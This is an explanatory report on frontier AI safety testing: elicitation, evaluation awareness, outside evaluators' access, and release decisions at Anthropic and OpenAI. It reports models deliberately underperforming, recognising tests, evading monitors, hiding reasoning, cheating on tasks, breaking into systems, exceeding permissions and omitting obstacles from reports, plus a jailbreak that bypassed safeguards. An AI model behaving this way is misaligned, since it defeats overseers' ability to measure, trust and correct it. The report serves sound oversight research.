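A longer window does little good if the tests measure the wrong thing. One common fault is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out the most a model can do. Testers may give it poor tools, too few attempts or no chance to reason step by step. If a model solves a hacking task on 20% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can check the results will make ten attempts. When time is short, testers may skip extra attempts and special training, which makes the model look safer than it is.

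A model may also deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic considered in its August 2026 risk report that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faced, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had not found this behavior but cannot rule it out, because tests ranked the model among Anthropic's most capable at completing covert side tasks without detection.

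Another fault is testing only the first answer, because a user can approach a harmful request gradually through messages that may each look innocent. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* cites an example from Anthropic's November guidance, in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to each answer, and it fails the tested model if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. Even if each answer has only an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 18% of conversations with 20 answers would contain at least one harmful answer.

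Simulated users may not behave like real people. A model would look safer if its simulated users gave up after three refusals than if they kept trying for an hour. Anthropic advises developers to state how simulated users might differ from real people and to compare them with real use where possible.

Refusal rates can mislead in either direction. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals but leaves a person in crisis without support. It may also refuse to tell a company how to protect itself from a cyberattack. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals together, so that people notice if engineers improve one score by making the other worse.

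Automatic graders add further errors. They can favour longer answers, prefer models from their own developer, or pass an answer that contains dangerous instructions because it also contains a warning. Kumari reports a separate test in which one model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases when judging proposals for safety research. Judging proposals is harder than spotting instructions for a weapon, so the figure does not apply directly to safety tests, but it gives good reason to check each grader on the task it will perform.

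Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because better graders and longer conversations do not solve it. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts from the automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema found the wording of these results confusing and objected that Anthropic barely estimated whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

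That gap makes the audit's other scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of its tests, it will misbehave in only 1.14% of them, and the company will underestimate the real rate by almost half. Doing a hundred times as many runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Tests can also overestimate the danger. In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, the instructions had described a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may attack more freely than in ordinary work. OpenAI's finding that some models respect warnings more in real use than in tests is consistent with this.

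More realistic tests should help. OpenAI has models continue real user conversations, with identifying details removed, which contain fewer artificial clues than invented scenarios. But agents can still notice inconsistencies when another model simulates the tools, and a test that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The company therefore has to keep rebuilding tests it had hoped to reuse.

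## Giving outside evaluators time and access

People who overlook a danger when designing a company's safety tests may overlook it again when they read the results. Outside evaluators bring different assumptions and have less to gain from a launch, but they depend on the developer for access to the model and time to study it. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), they often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

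### How many days evaluators have had

System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes disclose how long outsiders had access to a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives most of the figures, with a rough conversion into business days. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

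| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time | Business days | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Alignment Research Center | Not stated | Unknown | Not the final version |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | A February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red-teamers | About ten weeks before launch, for the whole programme | Unknown for any one person | Several versions |
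| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 8 | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | First checkpoint four weeks before launch |
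| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Under a week | 5 at most | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | First checkpoint on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Not stated |
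| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints |

None of the evaluators whose time is known had the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as the minimum for most evaluations. METR came closest, with about 15 business days of work on GPT-5. It could have had about 20 if its access lasted from its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 until OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but public documents leave that unclear. METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, which gave OpenAI less than a week to act on them before the release.

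The guideline is a recommendation, and developers had released about half of these models before the EU published it in July 2025. Some models may also need less time. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", a category that would exclude a small update. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, used its own biology evaluations on GPT-5.5, and an evaluator that already has tests needs fewer days than one that must write them. Even so, three working days is very little for a new flagship model.

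The table probably doesn't represent the whole industry, because it includes only evaluations with published information about timing. A long testing programme can also spend little time on the version that is released. OpenAI's outside testers, for example, worked on snapshots of GPT-4o from several stages of its training.

The compilation ends in April 2026, but outside testing has continued. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's July system card. METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the date on the model's system card. METR must therefore have had access before the release, but we can't tell from the publication date how long it had.

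### Why Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left Apollo at most eight full working days before the release, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

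Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it needed to develop more experiments, which it expected to take significant time. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card that miclchen quotes. If Apollo had written that it found no serious problem, readers could have mistaken a few days of work for a full assessment.

The refusal did not delay the launch. An evaluator in Apollo's position can withhold its conclusion, but the developer decides whether to wait for one.

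### Limits that a count of days leaves out

An evaluator usually runs its tests on the developer's servers, and the developer can limit how many requests the evaluator sends at once. Suppose an evaluator may run 20 agents at a time on eight-hour tasks. In five full days it completes 300 runs, and if none fails, it can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100. If it splits that allowance equally with a second evaluator, each completes 150 runs and can rule out only rates above about 1 in 50. Both would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks.

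Someone also has to pay for the computing that evaluations require. METR, a non-profit, accepts no payment for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers meter use. This spares METR a large bill, but a developer that supplies the tokens also determines how many tests the evaluator can run.

Some tests require more than the ability to send requests to a model. When the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4, it wrote that to judge the model reliably it would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this warning and the group's admission that it had no formal access commitments from developers. This history is useful because people often assumed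 at the time that the group officially oversaw the companies.

An evaluator can review a developer's reasoning instead of running every test itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. A review like this can cover evidence that an evaluator could not collect from outside. But it relies on the company to answer honestly and to share documents that would weaken its case.

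Outside evaluators who are given a lot of material may not have time to review it all. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even if they had split the 70,000 messages and files between them, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day to finish on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and warned that the agents had far worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

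All of these limits depend on the developer's goodwill. A developer can usually choose whom to invite, which version to provide and when access ends. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about getting access to the next model, even if nobody has threatened to exclude it. Europe's Code reduces this dependence only a little because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

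### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluators because tests of a final checkpoint miss what happens earlier, including the events behind the Hugging Face attack. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as well as on the model.

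Embedding evaluators also helps with the shortage of testing time. Evaluators who already know a company's systems can build tests months before a launch and follow a model through training. They could then use the release window to check what had changed, instead of spending half of it learning the tools.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work inside it to find dangers to the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner represents a public authority, and the bank cannot end the inspection by declining to renew a contract. AI evaluators have so far entered by agreement with the developer.

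### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and a month later it announced the first team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

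The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic intends to share such details, after an internal review, when an assessment requires them. METR also keeps the team separate from its other researchers, so even those who work with Anthropic on different projects cannot see what the team learns.

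METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the missing text, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

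Even when a company cannot veto a report about itself, redactions can weaken the report. In November METR published an estimate of Anthropic's pace of development, from a project separate from the embedded team. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made the work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they cannot see its evidence.

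Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. SecureBio has the lowest, at which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

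Accenture, a consulting company, has a different role because Anthropic pays for its work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but it chose to pay directly because it considered the work urgent. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is using a funding model it does not consider the best one.

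On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee would satisfy the last condition. The second is harder to meet for a consulting firm that makes money by helping companies and governments use AI. Accenture could lose work if it told its clients that a popular model was unsafe.

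METR has fewer financial conflicts because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who can evaluate frontier models often come from the small community that builds them, so a rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the best candidates. Requiring evaluators to disclose their ties and to wait before evaluating a former employer would be more practical.

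Evaluators can also have a stake in the company they test. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 before its release, a large effort compared with those in the table above. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so its work is better evidence about the model than about OpenAI's openness to independent scrutiny.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation when METR and Redwood Research reviewed its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The agreement for the review let the two evaluators publish only a broad summary.

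In November it announced a larger programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it linked to its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord. The four assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it will study | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
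| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team plans to examine whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide training data, results from reinforcement learning with the models' reasoning, and intermediate checkpoints that the team can query. OpenAI can withhold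 material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, search the monitoring records and design experiments to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, without settling its scope.

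Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the workspace. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

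Under these terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. Other evaluators should want the same arrangement. The public will learn less than the committee, particularly about internal models, but the committee has power over launches. The published terms don't require any release to wait for these findings.

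Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of bad behaviour and correct them. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire had turned it down. The reported refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to research assistance than to an audit.

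### Who may talk to OpenAI's staff

Documents can show an evaluator what a company planned to do, but employees are more likely to know about an ignored alert or a test that a manager cut short. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee outside that group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule might well deter someone with a complaint about a manager from approaching them.

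Apollo can also publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, since an engineer may know only part of a story. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of a report whenever Apollo cannot find other evidence for it.

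METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's rules for Apollo fall well short of that. By contrast, Anthropic encouraged its employees to treat METR's team as colleagues.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give outside evaluators "employee-like access". After the November announcement, critics said that an employee would have far more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of the projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

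Former employees made similar complaints. Mikita Balesni, quoted by thezvi, saw outside assessors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He thought Altman's promise had already settled the issue. According to thezvi, Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three considered the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. The firings, whatever the reasons for them, could make current employees more cautious about speaking to assessors.

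Some of these critics have a grievance against OpenAI, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing it. But their central point does not depend on their word, because Transluce, which agreed to the terms and needs OpenAI's cooperation, also wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is probably true, and Apollo and Transluce will see material that outsiders rarely get. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the programme falls short of the pledge, because Anthropic had no standards to follow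 a month earlier either and gave METR broader access.

A pilot with narrow access can still produce useful findings if its conclusions are equally narrow. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December concern among Nightingale's researchers that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, Apollo would face a choice similar to the one it faced with Opus 4.6, but this time it has secured the right to explain publicly what it could not assess.

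### A checklist for outside assessments

Readers can use these questions to judge how much weight to give an assessment. None of the arrangements above would pass on every point, because the developer chose the evaluator in each case.

For time:

- How many business days did the evaluator spend with a working model? The gap between first access and launch may be much longer. For a substantially new model, fewer than 20 calls for an explanation.
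- How many runs could it complete, and how rare a failure could they detect?
- Did it test the version that customers received, with the same safeguards? If it tested an earlier checkpoint, did anyone repeat the important tests?
- Did the developer receive the results early enough to fix a fault or postpone the launch?
- Did the evaluator state which questions it had no time to answer?

For independence:

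- Who paid for the work and the computing? Does the evaluator own shares in the developer, or sell it other services?
- Who approved the individual assessors, and have any of them recently worked for the developer?
- Could the evaluator choose its own questions and pursue an unexpected finding?
- Could employees speak to it privately, without the developer selecting them or learning their names?
- Could it publish an unfavourable conclusion without permission, and disclose any refusals and redactions?
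- Did someone outside management, with the power to stop the release, receive the full report?

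## Deciding whether to release, limit or hold a model

By the end of a release window, a company has its test results and perhaps a report from outside evaluators, and staff and customers are waiting for the launch. Its frontier safety policy may rule out some options but usually leaves more than one. Whoever decides then has to weigh the fairly certain drawbacks of limiting or holding the model against a harm that may never happen.

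### The options

A company can do more than approve or reject a launch:

| Choice | What the company gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release in full | The chance to find more faults first | Any fault the tests missed reaches every customer |
| Release with some abilities blocked | Customers who need those abilities, and harmless requests that the block catches by mistake | Someone gets around the block |
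| Release to a few | Most sales, for a time | A chosen customer misuses the model or loses control of it |
| Delay | Sales during the delay, and perhaps a lead over rivals | The extra tests miss the fault, or the model does damage inside the company |
| Cancel | The cost of training and all later sales | Staff may still use the model |

Companies often combine these approaches, and a staged release can also provide evidence that earlier tests cannot. Suppose the first 100 organisations to receive a model each run 1,000 agent tasks a day for two weeks. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would occur about 140 times, so the company's monitoring would have many chances to detect it, whereas tests before release could easily miss it. The company would learn much less about jailbreaks, because carefully chosen customers seldom attack the safeguards.

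Restrictions also need preparation, since a company must be able either to recognise the requests it wants to block or to check who its customers are. A company that can do neither may have to choose between releasing the model in full and holding it.

### What two more weeks of testing are worth

A simple rule is to keep testing while the expected loss that the tests would prevent exceeds the loss from delay. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

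Suppose an invented company loses $10 million for every day it holds back a finished model, so two more weeks of tests cost it $140 million. Its staff think there is a 5% chance that the model has a severe flaw, and a 40% chance that the extra tests would find the flaw if it exists. The chance that the tests find a severe flaw is then 5% × 40% = 2%. If *L* is the loss that the company avoids by finding it, the delay pays when

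0.02 × *L* > $140 million

or when *L* exceeds $7 billion.

This assumes that the company pays for all the damage, but it might pay for only a tenth, for instance because victims cannot trace an attack to its model. The company still needs to avoid $7 billion of its own losses to justify waiting, so the total loss to society would then have to exceed $70 billion.

When the potential damage falls between those two figures, the company's interests conflict with everyone else's. If the flaw would cause $20 billion of damage, the extra tests prevent an expected loss of $400 million, nearly three times what the delay costs. But the company would bear only $40 million of that loss, so it does better by releasing without the tests. This can happen even if nobody involved is reckless. If courts made the company pay for half the damage, the damage needed to make testing worthwhile for it would fall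 from $70 billion to $14 billion.

Better tests can be as valuable as longer ones. Raising the chance of finding the flaw from 40% to 80% in the same two weeks would lower the avoided loss needed to justify the delay to $3.5 billion. Repeating the same kind of test becomes harder to justify. After two weeks without a finding, the chance that the model has the flaw falls from 5% to about 3.1%. If another two weeks of testing would again have a 40% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, the avoided loss needed to justify them rises to about $11.4 billion.

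The rule also helps explain why companies like restricted releases. If the company could earn 70% of the new model's income while blocking its most dangerous ability, two more weeks of testing that ability would cost $42 million instead of $140 million, and the threshold would fall to $2.1 billion. This works only if the block holds, because otherwise the flaw could cause damage during the extra tests.

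### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on guesses. If the chance of a severe flaw is 1% instead of 5%, the threshold rises from $7 billion to $35 billion. Nobody can measure this probability for a new model, and people who want to launch can choose a low one without lying. The company should therefore write down its estimates before it sees the latest results.

The cost of delay is also uncertain. A delay may only postpone some of the company's income, or the company may lose a customer to a rival for years. The calculation leaves out customers' losses. If a delay deprived hospitals and security teams of another $5 million in benefits a day, the cost to society would be $210 million and society's threshold would be $10.5 billion.

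The example assumes that finding the flaw prevents the whole loss. But engineers still have to fix it and test the new version, which takes more time, and the fix may fail. A company may also be able to correct a flaw soon after release, in which case testing beforehand prevents only the damage done before the correction. However, stolen model weights and a dangerous biological recipe are much harder to recall than a faulty answer.

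An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. OpenAI's framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in losses as severe harm. On these figures, even a company that bore only a tenth of the damage should wait two weeks for a 2% chance of preventing such a loss. But a loss that large could exceed everything a smaller company owns, and since the company cannot pay more than it has, it would have too little reason to wait. If people could die, putting a price on their deaths would be a moral decision as much as a financial one.

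Finally, delaying a release does nothing about harm that a model causes before it reaches customers, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Two launches that the US government interrupted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned non-US citizens from using it and the related Mythos model because of the models' cyber capabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted after Amazon found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and let it search for software vulnerabilities.

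The restriction covered only some customers, but Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The suspension lasted until 1 July, when Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If that was right, the suspension prevented little harm, because attackers could have used those models instead. But Anthropic built a better defence before the model returned, so the government's objection led to an improvement. The newsletter does not include a technical comparison that would settle how serious the jailbreak was.

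Fixing such a jailbreak without damaging the product is difficult. *AI #173*, a commentary from the seventh day of the suspension, argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive abilities precisely enough. A model needs much the same skill to find bugs in a programmer's own code as to help an attacker break into someone else's. On this view, Anthropic would have to either permit requests to find bugs or remove much of Fable 5's ability to code. With its new system, Anthropic tried to avoid that choice by detecting the jailbreak itself.

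The suspension kept Fable 5 from its users for 19 days. At the invented company's rate of $10 million a day, that would cost $190 million, compared with $140 million for two weeks of testing before launch. But the risk of a suspension would rarely be enough to justify the tests. They would need about a 74% chance of preventing the suspension to pay for themselves, and a 2% chance would be worth only $3.8 million. A withdrawal after launch probably costs more per day than a delay, because customers have already begun to rely on the model, but the difference would have to be enormous to justify the tests.

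On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and postponed wider access at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" and opposed making such government control over access the long-term default. METR had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to begin with a small group.

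The request partly determined both companies' decisions. Neither could estimate the cost of a delay in advance without knowing which findings would lead the government to intervene, and both asked for a more predictable process.

### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted release

OpenAI had more time to prepare for the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

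By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

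OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its most dangerous ability. Organisations in its Daybreak programme received the model first, on 3 September, and OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to add other defenders through the programme's Daybreak Blue section.

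The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If we treat attempts as independent, an attacker who made ten such requests would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals. OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and a team that could respond to new jailbreaks at any hour.

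OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack other systems on its own. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after seeing how earlier models failed, so the large improvement is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

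OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that monitors could learn less from Astra's step-by-step reasoning than from its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

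The weaker monitoring also makes one of OpenAI's favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, but part of it could come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour in its reasoning. The ExploitGym result is less affected because OpenAI looked at what the model tried to do.

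Restricting cyber access reduced the danger from malicious customers more than the danger from the model acting on its own, because every paying customer would still get an agent that could use tools. OpenAI ran monitors on all tool use to address that risk. The decision to release was therefore only as sound as the alignment tests and the monitors, which were partly weakened. OpenAI disclosed the weakness at launch, so customers could take it into account.

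Holding Astra back for a few weeks was expensive. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. After the release, monitoring still used significant computing power and could interrupt harmless work, particularly by long-running agents. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task sent through the API would stop.

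The limits also hindered defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that they would prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This gives attackers with other tools longer to exploit those weaknesses. OpenAI announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, according to its *Safety* news page.

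### GPT-6.1 Astra: a planned release that OpenAI dropped

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

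Jain described a trade-off between obedience and what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. If an agent is asked to update a database and its password does not work, a lazy agent stops at once, while a persistent one might look for another approved way in but might also use a colleague's password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI judged it too willing to exceed its permission.

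The decision came at an awkward time. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, with Altman due to give the main speech. A new flagship model would have been an obvious announcement there. On the same day, technology executives were due at the White House to discuss AI, so OpenAI also had a reason to look careful.

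The direct cost was probably smaller than the publicity suggests, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and lost only the extra income the newer version would have brought. News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or chosen not to release it. In November, OpenAI described it as held back for more time, but GPT-6.2 Astra had already come out 50 days after the September announcement, so customers faced a delay of about seven weeks at most.

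It is hard to tell how well a model had to report its work before OpenAI would release it. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users, but later released the GPT-6.2 models while acknowledging that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. GPT-6.2 may have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect but worse than GPT-6. OpenAI could have made its reasoning clearer by publishing the scores of all three on the same tests.

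The public learned of the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Companies may have held other models without outsiders knowing, so we cannot infer from the known cases how often safety concerns stop a launch.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful new models. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), some of them thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

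The sources said that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to win rewards in training. The sources also said that some of the most advanced models reveal less of their reasoning, or produce false reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that if models became smarter than people, they would "be able to trick us successfully".

The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how representative they are of companies with thousands of employees. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's own account of GPT-6 Astra supports part of what the sources said, since it also describes a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. The unreleased models may be worse, which would explain why staff are more worried about them than the public is about the models on sale.

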